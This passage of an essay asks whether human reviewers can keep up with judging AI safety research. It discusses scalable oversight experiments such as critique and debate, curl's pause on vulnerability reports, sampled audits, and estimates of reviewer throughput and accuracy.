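The number of people also matters less than how many of them can judge difficult research. Fellowships are expected to train more than 2,000 newcomers to AI safety in 2026, but organisations are short of experienced researchers to mentor them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that automation will make such shortages worse, because people learn to judge work partly by doing the routine parts of it, and fewer juniors will become experts if AI takes over those parts. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments that give this some support. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood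 it less well than those who didn't, and were worse at finding bugs.

### Using AI to help people judge AI

If there won't be enough reviewers, each one has to judge faster or better. Scalable oversight aims to make that possible. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. In debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person picks the winner. A person who would not have found a flaw in a long argument may still recognise it when the opposing model points it out.

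In 2024, OpenAI tested whether CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code, could help people review code. Some reviewers wrote critiques with its help and others worked alone. Other reviewers who compared the critiques preferred the assisted ones more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

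Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University tested debate with human debaters in 2023. The judges had to answer hard questions about a story they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could quote short passages. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than these one-sided discussions.

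A 2024 study led by Akbir Khan had language models debate similar questions. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. But in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had found that reading one or two rounds of opposing arguments didn't help people answer such questions, so the format of the debate and the skill of the debaters seem to matter.

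In the debates that worked, the judges lacked information more than skill. The answer was in a text, and quoting it could often settle the argument. The specialists who checked facts better with help from AI agents also had sources to consult. Someone judging whether ten honesty tests rest on the same false assumption has no such source, and both debaters might overlook the assumption. These results are good reasons to expect AI to help people extract facts and review code, but only weak evidence that it would help them judge a whole safety case.

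The AI helpers in these experiments were general models or versions of them. A narrow helper can be enough for a narrow output, such as a proof assistant for a formal proof. But a helper that criticises a treaty or an alignment strategy has to find problems in any of the fields involved, so it probably needs broad knowledge. It doesn't need to act, because critiques and arguments are only text. Scalable oversight is therefore compatible with a ban on general agents, but not with a ban on all general models.

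Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Sampura Research, a new nonprofit, is building a "judge" that might ask a person for help when its AI part is unsure. The nonprofit plans to compare the judge with human reviewers and with AI alone, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. If the comparison also recorded the reviewers' hours, it would give a direct estimate of g.

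### Whether people can keep up

People have a good chance of coping if they control how much work reaches them. Curl's maintainers, for example, refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg wrote afterwards that they had rested and caught up on neglected work, that no emergency had occurred, and that paying customers hadn't suffered. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. In October, the project limited each contributor to two open changes (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). It also began handling reports of minor vulnerabilities in public, where more people can help assess them (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

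AI developers could choose what to check in a similar way. They could read everything that directly affects the decision to release a model, and only a sample of the routine experiments. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which independent auditors pick some of a company's research and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI. If nobody can explain a contribution, the company has to stop developing it until someone can. The audits would take little time because they cover only a sample, and they would tie the pace of research to what people understand.

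The opposing view is that the remaining work will keep growing and that competition will leave no time to do it. At the company He and colleagues studied, people kept producing changes when review fell behind, and the company had software do the reviewing instead. An AI company whose mistakes would mostly hurt others has even less reason to wait. Even curl's pause only postponed the problem. Stenberg belongs to other security teams that took no break in July, and they kept receiving reports at nearly the same rate. By October he was describing the maintainers as overloaded again.

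The evidence so far fits the pessimistic view better as a forecast of what companies will do if nothing constrains them than as a claim about what people can do. Curl could stop for a month partly because it had no competitors. The maintainers did the work well when they had time, so the evidence doesn't show that people are incapable of it.

The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that growth continues while the number of outputs that need judging doubles every year, reviewers can keep up only if the time they spend on each output falls by about 37% a year. AI help might achieve that for a few years on checkable work. It seems much less likely to do so for overall safety judgements, where nobody has shown that AI saves time.

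Reviewers need to be accurate as well as fast. Suppose a release decision depends on ten separate judgements, and reviewers get each one right 88% of the time, as the judges did in Khan's debates. If their errors are independent, they have only a 28% chance of getting all ten right, and they would need about 99% accuracy on each judgement to raise that chance to 90%.

A company can hire reviewers, measure how long they take, and plant mistakes to see how many they catch. If the reviewers can't keep up at an acceptable error rate, the company has to slow its own output, but it can't make its rivals do the same. The industry's pace would then depend on a law or an agreement that covers all the companies.
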